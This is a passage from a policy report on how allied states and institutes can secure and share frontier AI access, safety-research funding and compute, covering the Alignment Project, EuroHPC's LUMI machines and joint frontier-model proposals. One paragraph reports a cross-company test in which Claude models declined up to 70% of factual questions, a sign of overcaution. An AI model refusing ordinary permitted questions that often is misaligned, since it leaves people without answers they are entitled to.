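A company can also promise to contest an order. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to European customers to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. Such a pledge might make officials more careful, but customers would be without the service during the case unless a court quickly suspended the order.

Tiers of trusted states would suit an ally that can't negotiate a guarantee alone. Chatham House reports attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme at the June G7 summit, and warns that such talk will increase fears of a widening gap between countries with access and those without. RUSI asks who would set the tiers, on what published criteria, and how a country could appeal its placement.

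Nationality may also be a poor basis for tiers. South Korea is an American ally, but the US still had concerns about the telecommunications provider. Vetting each organisation's security and ownership would address the stated risk more directly, though it would take longer and cost more. Anthropic already sorts users this way, although its approval does not bind the US government. On 6 October it launched a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and announced that existing Glasswing members would move into one of them.

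The June order took effect immediately, on a Friday evening. Even a week's notice would have let partners finish urgent scans and test a substitute, but an enemy who already had access could have used that week too. A better rule might cut off suspicious or unvetted users immediately and give vetted defenders and evaluators time to adjust.

Such a rule would also need an agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first criterion. The government might have scored it differently, but the disagreement would at least have been about a stated criterion. Foreign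 governments should help write the standard if it will determine when they lose access.

A copy of the weights in an allied data centre would give the strongest protection, because nobody could switch it off from California, but it would also be the hardest to obtain. Handing over weights is much more clearly an export than answering queries remotely, so the US government would have stronger grounds to refuse a licence or attach conditions. Each extra site also gives thieves another target, and the developer risks losing control of its most valuable product. The copy would soon be outdated too, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Mythos 5.

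An escrow arrangement could reduce some of these risks. The developer would place an encrypted copy of the model abroad, and the host could unlock it only under agreed conditions, such as a cut-off during a major cyberattack. But the US government would probably not allow the export unless unlocking required its consent or the developer's, and the copy might then be unavailable when the host needed it.

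Open models avoid the problem because whoever hosts them can keep running them without anyone's permission. Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, was among the eight that reproduced the attack in Amazon's report, so an open model may be good enough for routine defensive work. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards open ones, many of them Chinese. A partner would still need a frontier model for the most difficult flaws, and some governments propose to build one together.

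## Pooled money and compute for safety research

Countries and institutes that can't count on access to a frontier model can still help pay for research on making such models safe. Nobody can withdraw the results once they are public, but free-riders can use them too. Despite that problem, the Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, tries to raise money for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control.

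### What the partners give

The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced new partners, a total of £27 million and the first 60 grants.

| Contribution | Partners | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | UK AISI and two other British public funders; the Canadian and Australian AI institutes | Canada: up to C$1 million |
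| Company cash | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Cloud credits | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5 million |
| Other company support | Anthropic, Microsoft | None |
| Philanthropy and venture capital | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and others | None |

The published amounts add up to about £11 million, less than half the total, so outsiders can't tell how much Britain pays. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also leaves unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits. The call for projects from CIFAR, the research organisation that handles Canada's share, lists the credits as an addition to the original £15 million.

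No known formula sets what each partner pays, and partners can attach conditions. Canada reserved its money for Canadian research. Such a condition makes it easier for a government to justify the expense at home, but it also stops the fund from moving the money to a better project abroad. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will receive C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, so C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of the four. Investors also get a private return, since they take a stake in any start-up they back.

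### Who chooses the projects

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and the 60 winners came from eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to the winners, the average grant was £450,000.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how the project selects proposals. Staff called research sponsors review the initial applications and help shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A panel that excludes these sponsors then assesses the full proposals, and a selection board makes the funding decisions. But according to the institute's *How to apply*, each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria and set its own grant terms, so the partners share an application process more than a budget.

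This makes the institute harder to replace than most of the donors. Another foundation could take the place of one that left, but few organisations have staff who can screen hundreds of alignment proposals and advise the winners. In February the British government promised a second round for the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The change need not affect existing grants, but a partner that wanted to fund a second group of projects would have to find another way to select them.

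### Why a pound of credits is not a pound of cash

Credits let the recipient use the donor's machines or models up to a stated value. The donor sets the price, decides which hardware is available and usually fixes an expiry date.

Suppose a cloud company donates £100,000 of credits and charges £4 for an hour on one of its chips. The researchers get 25,000 hours. If a competitor sells the same hour for £2.50, £100,000 in cash would have bought 40,000 hours. If the donor's chips would otherwise stand idle and each hour costs it £1 in electricity and upkeep, the gift costs the donor £25,000. If a fifth of the credits expire unused, the researchers use only 20,000 hours and the donor's cost falls to £20,000, but the announced value of the gift is still £100,000.

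When chips are scarce, however, the donor gives up paying customers, so the gift may cost it the full £100,000. Guaranteed access to its machines may also be worth more to a researcher than cash that can't buy such access. But credits can't pay salaries, and code written for one company's chips may need rewriting for another's. Credits for querying a commercial model are even more limited, because they don't let researchers examine or change the model's internal workings.

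A fund that mixes money and compute should report them separately. It could also ask cloud donors to state their contributions in chip-hours, with the chip type and expiry date, so that partners could compare offers.

### What competing companies share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists, to pay independent researchers for work such as better tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about three-quarters of the fund's initial total.

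In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about flaws in models and safeguards, attempts to misuse or attack the models, and capabilities of concern. They did not agree to share weights or training methods. A company gives up little competitive advantage by warning others about a new way to bypass safeguards, because the warning protects the recipient without helping it build a better product. Smaller developers outside the Forum may need the same warnings but have less to offer in exchange.

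In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary API with some external safeguards relaxed, but neither shared model weights.

The two companies published their findings in August. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most simulations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models declined far less often but made more errors. A company that tested only its own models might have assumed that its balance between caution and usefulness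 was normal.

This worked as an exchange because each company had something the other wanted to test, and either could have retaliated if the other misused its access. A small AI institute has no model to offer in return. The exercise also came too late to affect the release of any model it covered, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. The companies did not set a date for another round, and it is unclear whether they have held one since.

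### Why companies under-invest

Companies can benefit from shared safety work without contributing to it, and competition strengthens this incentive to free-ride. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a company gains market share by moving quickly, whereas its rivals would share the benefits if it slowed down or kept emergency staff on standby.

Mengesha adds that companies gain from staying vague, because a developer that states exactly when it would withdraw a model loses flexibility in dealing with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In climate experiments, contributions collapsed when players didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, even among players who would have preferred to cooperate.

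The paper is about preparing for failures, and this report extends its argument to research budgets. The argument probably holds for research that helps all developers equally, but less well for research that makes a company's own product more reliable, because customers will pay for reliability. A shared fund is therefore most useful for work that no single company can profit from, such as theory or methods for measuring very rare failures.

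Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans for specified emergencies, including what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. Good plans could earn access to public compute, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Both would give companies a private reason to contribute. The compute would matter less to a company that already owns large clusters, so its incentive would have to come mainly from the bond.

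### Who should pay for safety compute

A developer that gives compute to safety research has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research, which builds stronger models.

The model follows one developer through a "takeoff period" in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and total compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows progress by about 29%.

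Risk comes from each month a dangerous model runs and from each increase in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, but may not delay any capability by more than 12 months and may withhold only a limited amount of service from customers. In the main case, that limit is 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

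Taking compute for safety research from customers makes their service worse now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when capability research ends. How much the wait hurts them depends on how much of that freed compute they could use.

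Gan finds that it is better to take compute from customers than from capability research if customers' share of compute would exceed 63.5% after the takeoff period. If customers received all the freed compute, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, so the compute should come from them. If they received none of it, their share would stay at 45%, and some should come from capability research as well. Customers reach the 63.5% threshold when about 37% of the freed compute can serve them immediately, since 37% of 50 points is the 18.5 points needed to get there from 45%.

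Other assumptions can reverse the result even when customers could use all the compute. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, cutting it by a given amount causes less delay, and it becomes the less harmful source. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, which put at least 73% of compute spending outside paying customers. This suggests the share could exceed 64%, but some of the 73% may be safety work or internal use. The result also reverses if society accepts a much larger loss of service, because customers then have so little compute left that taking more hurts them badly. If the limit on that loss is 34.5%, capability research is always the less harmful source.

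The regulator should take more from customers near the start, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, this reduces the chance to 51%. Letting the regulator also cut capability research would lower it by less than one more percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, and the size of the reduction depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured well.

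The model doesn't include a coalition, and it represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay. For a coalition, it implies that the source of donated compute matters. A developer that donates compute it would otherwise have sold can keep racing to build stronger models just as fast. If partners also want their agreement to slow that race, they have to ask for compute taken from capability research and find a way to check where it came from.

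### A shared cluster for safety research

Several countries could build a cluster together and reserve it for safety research instead of relying on donated machine time. Researchers would not lose access because a company let it expire, and they could run experiments too large for a typical grant. The members would still depend on American chips. They would also depend on the host country unless they had copies of their data and somewhere else to work.

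Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that safety research can also improve a model's abilities. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both better behaved and more useful. Cooperation on safety could therefore advance the whole field or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose national security secrets or let a partner hide a backdoor in jointly built systems.

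A shared cluster would be especially exposed to the second danger. A country with few chips gains more from it than a country with many, and its engineers learn to run large training jobs. Monitoring would help only partly. A cloud operator can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. The members would have to judge each project before it ran and check its results afterwards.

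Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on shared protocols and ways to verify what others are doing with AI. They also describe a case where the leader gained by giving technology away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made accidents less likely and were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Research on verification could perhaps meet similar conditions, but a general-purpose cluster open to rivals probably couldn't.

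The danger is smaller among allies, for whom delay may be the bigger problem. ITER, the international fusion project, pools the money and expertise of rival powers but is nine years behind schedule. A cluster even two years late would open with outdated chips. Demand for a very large machine is also unproven, since many of the Alignment Project's grants go to mathematics, economics and statistics, which may need little compute. Allies could start by reserving time on existing machines for safety work and build a cluster only if good projects were waiting for compute.

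### Money from the companies under study

OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If it withdrew, the fund could support about 12 fewer projects at the average grant size. A fund that expects to ask OpenAI for more money has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the company, even if nobody there asks it to.

In reply, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money doesn't influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. OpenAI also joined months after applications had closed, so it could hardly have shaped what researchers proposed in the first round. The mix of funders and the separate assessment panel offer some protection too, and the institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage.

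These safeguards have gaps. Because funders can apply their own scoring, a company could favour some projects in a later round. Limits on publication depend on who funds a project, and the UK AI Security Institute tells applicants to check the funder's requirements before releasing results. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Zico Kolter, one of the fund's expert advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. The UK AI Security Institute lists only his university post. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, and there is no sign that Kolter influenced a grant, but the fund should disclose the connection.

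Company money probably influences what researchers study more than what they find. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders can explore theory and unfashionable ideas. This division of work is reasonable, but it leaves the study of OpenAI's newest models largely to OpenAI. Most of the projects the fund has described develop general methods, so they contain little that a company would want to suppress. The conflict of interest would be much greater if the same money paid for tests of the donor's own products, which is why the researchers who proposed rules for embedded evaluators wanted pay that didn't depend on the findings.

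The Alignment Project could reduce the remaining doubt with little effort by publishing who funded each grant, any extra scoring a funder applied and any restrictions on publication. It could also use public or philanthropic money for projects that examine a donor's models, and reserve the companies' money for other projects.

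## Shared supercomputers in Europe

A coalition that wanted its own cluster for safety research could model its contract on that of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers together and divide the machine time. EuroHPC's machines serve science and industry, and the EU did not create it for AI safety. It matters for AI coalitions because it has an explicit rule for what each member pays and receives, which the network of AI institutes and the Alignment Project both lack.

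### The contribution rule

Under a 2021 EU regulation, the EU pays up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs of a top-class supercomputer. The state that hosts the machine, or a consortium of states, pays the rest. The EU's share of the machine's time equals its share of the total cost, and the states divide the remaining time among themselves. For mid-range machines, the EU's limit is 35%.

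The total includes running costs because a host could otherwise pay for years of electricity and maintenance without earning any extra hours.

The EU's share of computing time is free for public bodies and for small companies' own research, and anyone in the EU or in an associated country such as Norway can apply. Companies pay market prices for commercial work, which can take up at most 20% of the EU's share. If the EU holds half of a machine, commercial work can use up to a tenth of the machine's total time. Each state decides how to use its own hours.

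The host signs an agreement before EuroHPC buys anything. It has to prove that its government or consortium will cover the remaining costs, promise users a certain quality of service, and submit audited usage figures every January. The EU's Court of Justice settles disputes over the agreement. Only members that pay for the machines vote on buying and running them.

Free-riding is difficult under this rule because a state that pays nothing towards a machine gets no national hours on it. Its researchers can still apply for the EU's hours, but if the state is an EU member, it has already helped pay for those through the EU budget.

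### LUMI and LUMI-AI

LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, opened in June 2022. Computer Weekly puts its cost at €202 million, half from the EU and half from a consortium of ten countries. It was the third-fastest supercomputer in the world in May 2023, according to Sigma2, which provides Norway's national supercomputers. The principle in the 2021 regulation also applies to LUMI, although EuroHPC ordered it earlier. Lappalainen's *LUMI for Business* explains that members receive time according to their investment, that peer review decides who uses the EU's half, and that each country treats its own share as an extension of its national machines.

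The consortium's €101 million therefore bought half of LUMI's computing time. A member that paid €5 million would have covered 2.5% of the cost, and the same share of time is equivalent to having all of LUMI for nine days a year. In practice, its researchers would use small parts of the machine for much longer.

The successor, LUMI-AI, allows a calculation with a real payment. CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* gives a contract value of €387.8 million, which EuroHPC and six countries share equally. CSC is the Finnish computing centre that will host the machine. Norway is paying €20.4 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). If the six countries divide their half in proportion to their payments and the machine runs all year, the time works out like this:

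| Payer | Payment | Share of time | Equivalent days of the whole machine per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EuroHPC | €193.9 million | 50.0% | 182.5 |
| Norway | €20.4 million | 5.3% | 19 |
| Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Czechia together | €173.5 million | 44.7% | 163 |

The six could agree on a different division, since the regulation leaves that to them. The contract also covers only the purchase, installation and maintenance of the machine. The budget for the whole project is over €612 million.

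### What a small member and the host gain

If Norway spent its €20.4 million alone at the same prices, it would get a machine one-nineteenth the size of LUMI-AI. Over a year, the smaller machine would do as much computing as Norway's share of LUMI-AI, but it would run large jobs more slowly. A job that needs a quarter of LUMI-AI for four days would take at least 19 days on the smaller machine, and might not fit in its memory.

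Norway also avoids the cost of another data centre, and its researchers can compete for time on the EU's half of LUMI-AI. Sigma2 reports that Norway's share of LUMI-AI will provide more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. Part of that difference comes from newer technology rather than from sharing.

Hosting LUMI gives Finland more than computing hours. Its engineers learn to install and run very large machines, and LUMI describes the investment as making CSC's data centre one of the largest in its field. EuroHPC considers a host's record when it chooses a site, so this experience also helps Finland compete for later machines. To spread this advantage, the 2021 regulation makes a state that hosts a top-class or mid-range machine wait at least five years after its selection before it competes to host the next generation. Finland will still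 have hosted both LUMI and LUMI-AI. After five years or more, a host may also be able to take over a top-class machine by paying its remaining value.

### AI factories and gigafactories

In 2024 the EU added AI factories, which combine a supercomputer designed for AI with staff who help researchers and start-ups use it. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running these supercomputers, as it does for other top-class machines. LUMI-AI belongs to one of these factories.

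Gigafactories are larger and rely mostly on private money. The amendment that allows them took effect on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must pay at least as much. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

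Suppose the equipment costs €3 billion. The EU and the states as a group each pay €510 million and get 17% of the computing time, and the consortium pays €1.98 billion and gets 66%. If running the gigafactory costs another €1 billion over its life, the EU will have paid about 13% of the total for its 17% of the time. Unlike the older rule, this one gives no computing time in return for paying running costs such as electricity. The consortium presumably accepts this because it still has two-thirds of the time to use or sell.

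The amendment also requires representatives of the Commission and the paying states to approve certain decisions in advance, such as moving critical equipment out of the EU, changing the ultimate owner, or giving access to a foreign organisation that raises security concerns. When EuroHPC's governing board makes decisions about this public body, each state's votes are proportional to the money it has committed. A small contributor therefore has little influence over how the gigafactory is run, though it can be sure of its hours.

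### States that can't pay

A state that can't pay its share can't host a machine or get national hours. The 2021 regulation lets states count money from the EU's regional funds as their own contribution, which helps poorer members. The 2026 amendment added the EU's pandemic recovery fund, provided that states transferred the money by 31 August 2026.

Inexperience can be an obstacle as well as lack of money. Applicants for the EU's computing time must pass peer review, and those from countries with experienced computing centres probably write better proposals. The governing board monitors how much of this time each country's users receive and can propose extra support for those with less skill.

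A member's failure to pay can also hurt members that have paid. If the states or private members contribute late or too little, the Commission may reduce, suspend or end the EU's funding of EuroHPC.

Even paying members are guaranteed a share only of the machine they paid for. The Netherlands became the eleventh member of the LUMI consortium once the machine was fully operational, according to IT4Innovations' *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*, and received its own national share. But only six of the eleven have joined LUMI-AI, which will eventually replace LUMI, according to Sigma2's *A new chapter with LUMI-AI*. Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland will then have no national share in Kajaani unless they buy one. They may have preferred to invest elsewhere. Still, a country that relies on shared compute has to pay for a share of a new machine every few years,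 perhaps with different partners.

### The host's control and the American chips

EuroHPC will own LUMI-AI, but CSC, its Finnish host, will control physical access to it. If CSC refused to serve a partner's researchers, EuroHPC could take it to court, though a ruling might come after the research had lost its value. A refusal is unlikely, since Finland would risk losing its partners' money for the next machine. A fire or a long power failure is probably the greater danger, because it would stop every member's work at once.

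The dependence on suppliers is more serious. According to Sigma2, the American company HPE built LUMI with AMD, an American chip designer. Bull, a French company, will build LUMI-AI, but it will probably need American processors too. The 2026 amendment lets EuroHPC negotiate joint contracts through which gigafactories can buy advanced AI processors. These contracts may bring lower prices or earlier delivery, but they won't protect buyers from an American export ban.

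A ban would work more slowly than the order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. The machine in Kajaani would keep running with the chips it already had, although repairs could become difficult and an upgrade impossible. Members would have months or years to adjust. A coalition that fears a sudden cut-off therefore has a strong reason to own machines instead of renting access to them.

### The gap to commercial clusters

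Europe's most powerful AI factories will have up to 25,000 advanced processors, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The Council of the European Union expects them to develop mainly middle-range models and estimates that the next frontier models will need at least three or four times as many processors.

Even that would be small compared with the largest companies' compute. If each processor were equivalent to two and a half Nvidia H100s, 25,000 of them would provide less than 4% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a gigafactory with 100,000 would provide about 15%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's compute is spread over many sites and has presumably grown since.

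EuroHPC is also slow. It chose Finland to host LUMI-AI in December 2024, called for tenders in May 2025 and had signed the contract by the end of August 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). CSC expects the machine in the second half of 2027. If the total computing power of newly sold AI chips keeps doubling every nine months, quarterly sales will by then be 11 to 16 times what they were when EuroHPC chose the site, measured in computing power. Some of the delay comes from the protections that make the arrangement trustworthy, such as open competition for the site and the supplier.

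These limits rule out training a frontier model on LUMI-AI, but they matter less for much safety work. Researchers can use a small part of such a machine to test open models or study how medium-sized ones work internally. Testing closed models would still require the developer's permission, whatever the size of the cluster.

### Using the machines for AI safety

European law allows safety testing on these machines. The Commission's original plan for AI factories, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29* (2024), listed testing, evaluating and validating large AI models among their main uses. IEU Monitoring's account of the adopted law also mentions testing. These provisions are not evidence of safety research, though, because testing also includes a start-up checking whether its product works. The law's title, as given in the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups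 to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that start-ups were the priority.

The contribution rule does not change that priority. It prevents governments from free-riding on machine time but not on safety research, so each has a reason to give its hours to its own scientists and companies.

EuroHPC could correct this by reserving some of the EU's hours, since the governing board sets the conditions for using them. One-twentieth of the EU's half of LUMI-AI would equal nine days a year on the whole machine. At the contract price, that share is worth just under €10 million over the machine's life. Start-ups would lose some time, but no state would have to give up any of its own hours.

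Two other provisions could help an AI institute. The EU can request direct access for work it considers essential in an emergency or for its security, so evaluators might be able to test a dangerous open model without waiting for peer review. The 2026 amendment also dropped a requirement that EuroHPC machines focus on civilian uses, which may make it easier to run tests for security agencies.

### Apertus and donated compute

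Apertus, an open language model built in Switzerland, shows how a group can share compute without a formula. Several organisations run copies of it that answer users' questions free of charge. An opinion article in the Taipei Times lists Amazon Web Services in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway, AI Singapore, and national computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, offers the public access to the model online.

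No known rule sets what each donor must supply or for how long, so a donor can join without years of negotiation and offer whatever it has to spare. It can presumably also leave when it needs its machines elsewhere, much as a company can let its cloud credits expire.

Suppose six donors each answer a sixth of the questions and one stops. The other five have to answer a fifth each, or 20% more than before. Users may not notice if the remaining donors have spare machines, but otherwise they will have to wait longer or ask fewer questions. If a donor that had been answering half of the questions stopped, the others would have to double their work, and the service might fail.

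Apertus would remain available, because its weights are public and a new donor could start running it. Answering questions also divides easily into small, separate jobs, so a machine in Singapore can take over from one in Norway. A long training run is much harder to move. A donor that left halfway through could waste weeks of work, and the remaining donors might not have a large enough machine to finish the run.

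*AI Multilateralism*, by Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, argues that middle powers should build much more shared infrastructure in this way, and that a recent cross-border prototype shows the idea is feasible. Taylor was a Public AI Fellow in 2025, so he isn't a disinterested observer. Apertus does show that organisations in several countries will donate compute to a common service, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep donating if demand grew tenfold or their own customers needed the chips. A safety coalition could rely on donated compute for short tests that can wait a week, but it would be safer to pay for guaranteed hours when work has to finish on time.

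## Proposals for middle powers to build frontier AI together

Europe's shared supercomputers are too small to train a frontier model. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that middle powers pool enough money, chips and people to build one. The members would own the model, so no American company or official could switch it off. No such project exists yet, and only one of the main proposals includes a budget.

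### The plans

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, published at Oxford, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together. These countries have researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Members would train models on computers that their governments have already built or planned, some of them linked across borders. Most training data is public, so members would mainly share the cost of paying experts to label and check examples. They would also pursue research that might need less compute, such as new methods of reasoning, instead of trying to match American spending.

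The Oxford group is optimistic about talent because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes anyone who comes from such a country, even a Canadian who has spent 20 years in San Francisco, so it is weak evidence of how many would move.

ECFR wants the EU to start a club of middle powers that would look for alternatives to today's methods, share compute and offer the results to poorer countries. An ECFR researcher also contributed to *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper for the G7 by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues. It recommends a shared cluster for public-interest research as a first step, so that states can gain experience and trust before they pay for a joint frontier model. But the paper also urges governments to shift public money towards lighter, specialised models, which is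 hard to reconcile with a frontier project. It doesn't explain what part the United States, a G7 member, would play.

The most detailed plan is in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written just after the June order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

| | Abecassis and colleagues | ECFR | Bioni and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | None named | EU; possibly Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea | "Like-minded economies" | EU, Canada, Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea invited |
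| Cost | No total | None given | None given | $500 billion over four years |
| Timetable | No dates, but soon | None given | Cluster first, joint model later | Frontier model about two years after launch |
| Governance | States oversee independent managers | EU leads; no rules given | Joint, with high transparency | Founders run it like a company; each state appoints a senior "czar" |
| Safety | A goal, and a way to attract researchers | Joint regulation might come later | Members evaluate models jointly | Mentioned in passing |

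Leicht budgets $275–300 billion for about 3 million chips and their data centres. Staff would cost $65 billion, and buying roughly half of the members' AI companies would cost $25 billion. Another $25 billion would pay for temporary compute, including government supercomputers taken over from researchers. About $16 billion would go to energy and access to foreign AI agents. The remaining $80 billion, which he describes as effectively a package of bribes, would maintain support from voters and industries, for example through electricity subsidies.

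These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. He calls his figures guesses, and at least one looks wrong. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his proposed salaries of $5–8 million a year, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The difference is too small to affect the total much.

He also plans more carefully than the others for a member leaving. Members would irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and a state that left early would lose its stake in the company. But he expects no government to attempt any of this. He offers the essay to enthusiasts as a plan and to sceptics as a demonstration that the idea is absurd.

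### Why pooling helps training more than use

The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it, but the cost of running it rises with every user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article that accompanies the Oxford paper, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies.

Suppose developing a model costs €5 billion a year and running it for one country's users costs €400 million. A country that does both alone pays €5.4 billion. If five such countries split the development cost equally, each pays €1 billion for development plus €400 million for its own users, or €1.4 billion in total, which is 74% less.

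If use then grows tenfold, a country acting alone pays €9 billion and a member of the group pays €5 billion. Each member still saves €4 billion, but this is now only 44% of what it would pay alone. Each member also needs ten times as much computing capacity to run the model, and if it has to rent this from an American cloud company, it becomes dependent again.

Member countries can share the cost of some AI use instead of each paying for its own. Leicht expects a frontier developer's own AI agents to do much of its research. The cost of running these agents doesn't depend on the number of outside users, so members can share it in the same way as the cost of training.

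### Dividing the bill by national income

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, divides its costs among member states in proportion to their national income, and its rules allow a cap on any one state's contribution. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* used average net national income over three years to even out good and bad years. The Council of member states approves a new scale each year. According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, Germany's share for 2026 is 20.4% and France's is 13.0%.

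These percentages reflect relative income, so they can also be used to split the cost of other joint projects. Suppose Germany, France, Belgium, Denmark and Finland start an AI programme that costs €10 billion a year. Their CERN shares add up to 39.33%. Germany's share is 20.44%, which is 51.97% of that total, so it would pay €5.197 billion a year.

| Member | CERN share, 2026 | Share among the five | Payment (€ million) | Payment with a 45% ceiling (€ million) |
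|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | 20.44% | 51.97% | 5,197 | 4,500 |
| France | 12.96% | 32.96% | 3,296 | 3,775 |
| Belgium | 2.82% | 7.16% | 716 | 820 |
| Denmark | 1.87% | 4.76% | 476 | 545 |
| Finland | 1.24% | 3.15% | 315 | 360 |
| Total | 39.33% | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The 45% ceiling is only an illustration. Germany stops paying at €4,500 million, and the others split the remaining €5,500 million by income, so each pays about 15% more than without the ceiling. A ceiling makes the programme less dependent on one treasury, but poorer members have to cover the difference.

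CERN's funding formula saves members from renegotiating every expense. But CERN's budget is only about 1.2 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 252 million. Germany would pay about 20 times as much for the AI programme. Parliaments that accept the formula for a physics laboratory may not accept it for contributions that large, especially if one member's companies seem to be getting most of the benefit.

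Abecassis and colleagues would adapt the rule to let members contribute compute, data or staff as well as money, and would give each member access in proportion to its contribution. Someone would then have to price those contributions, which is as difficult as valuing cloud credits.

### When one member has the chips

National income measures what a state can pay, but its bargaining power depends on whether the others can proceed without it. Suppose each member values the model at 1.4 times its share of the bill. The five together then receive €14 billion of benefits for €10 billion, a gain of €4 billion. Suppose also that they can keep outsiders from using the model and that only Finland has the chips.

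Three members are now indispensable. Finland has the chips, and without either Germany or France, the others' benefits would be less than €10 billion. The Shapley value (each member's average added value) divides the gain as follows:

- Germany, France and Finland could run the programme by themselves. They would receive €12.33 billion of benefits, a gain of €2.33 billion, which they split equally. Each gets €777 million.
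- Belgium would add €1.00 billion of benefits, but only if the other three took part. The four split this equally, at €251 million each.
- Denmark would add €0.67 billion on the same condition, or €167 million each for itself and the three indispensable members.

Finland's share of the gain is therefore 777 + 251 + 167, or about €1,194 million after rounding. The model itself is worth only €440 million to Finland, so the others would have to pay it about €754 million a year. Under the CERN rule, Finland would instead pay €315 million. A real negotiation would probably end between the two, but if the treaty ignored the difference, Finland would have a good reason to reopen it later.

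If Finland had all the researchers instead, the calculation would be the same at first. But researchers, unlike a data centre, can move, and Germany could try to hire them.

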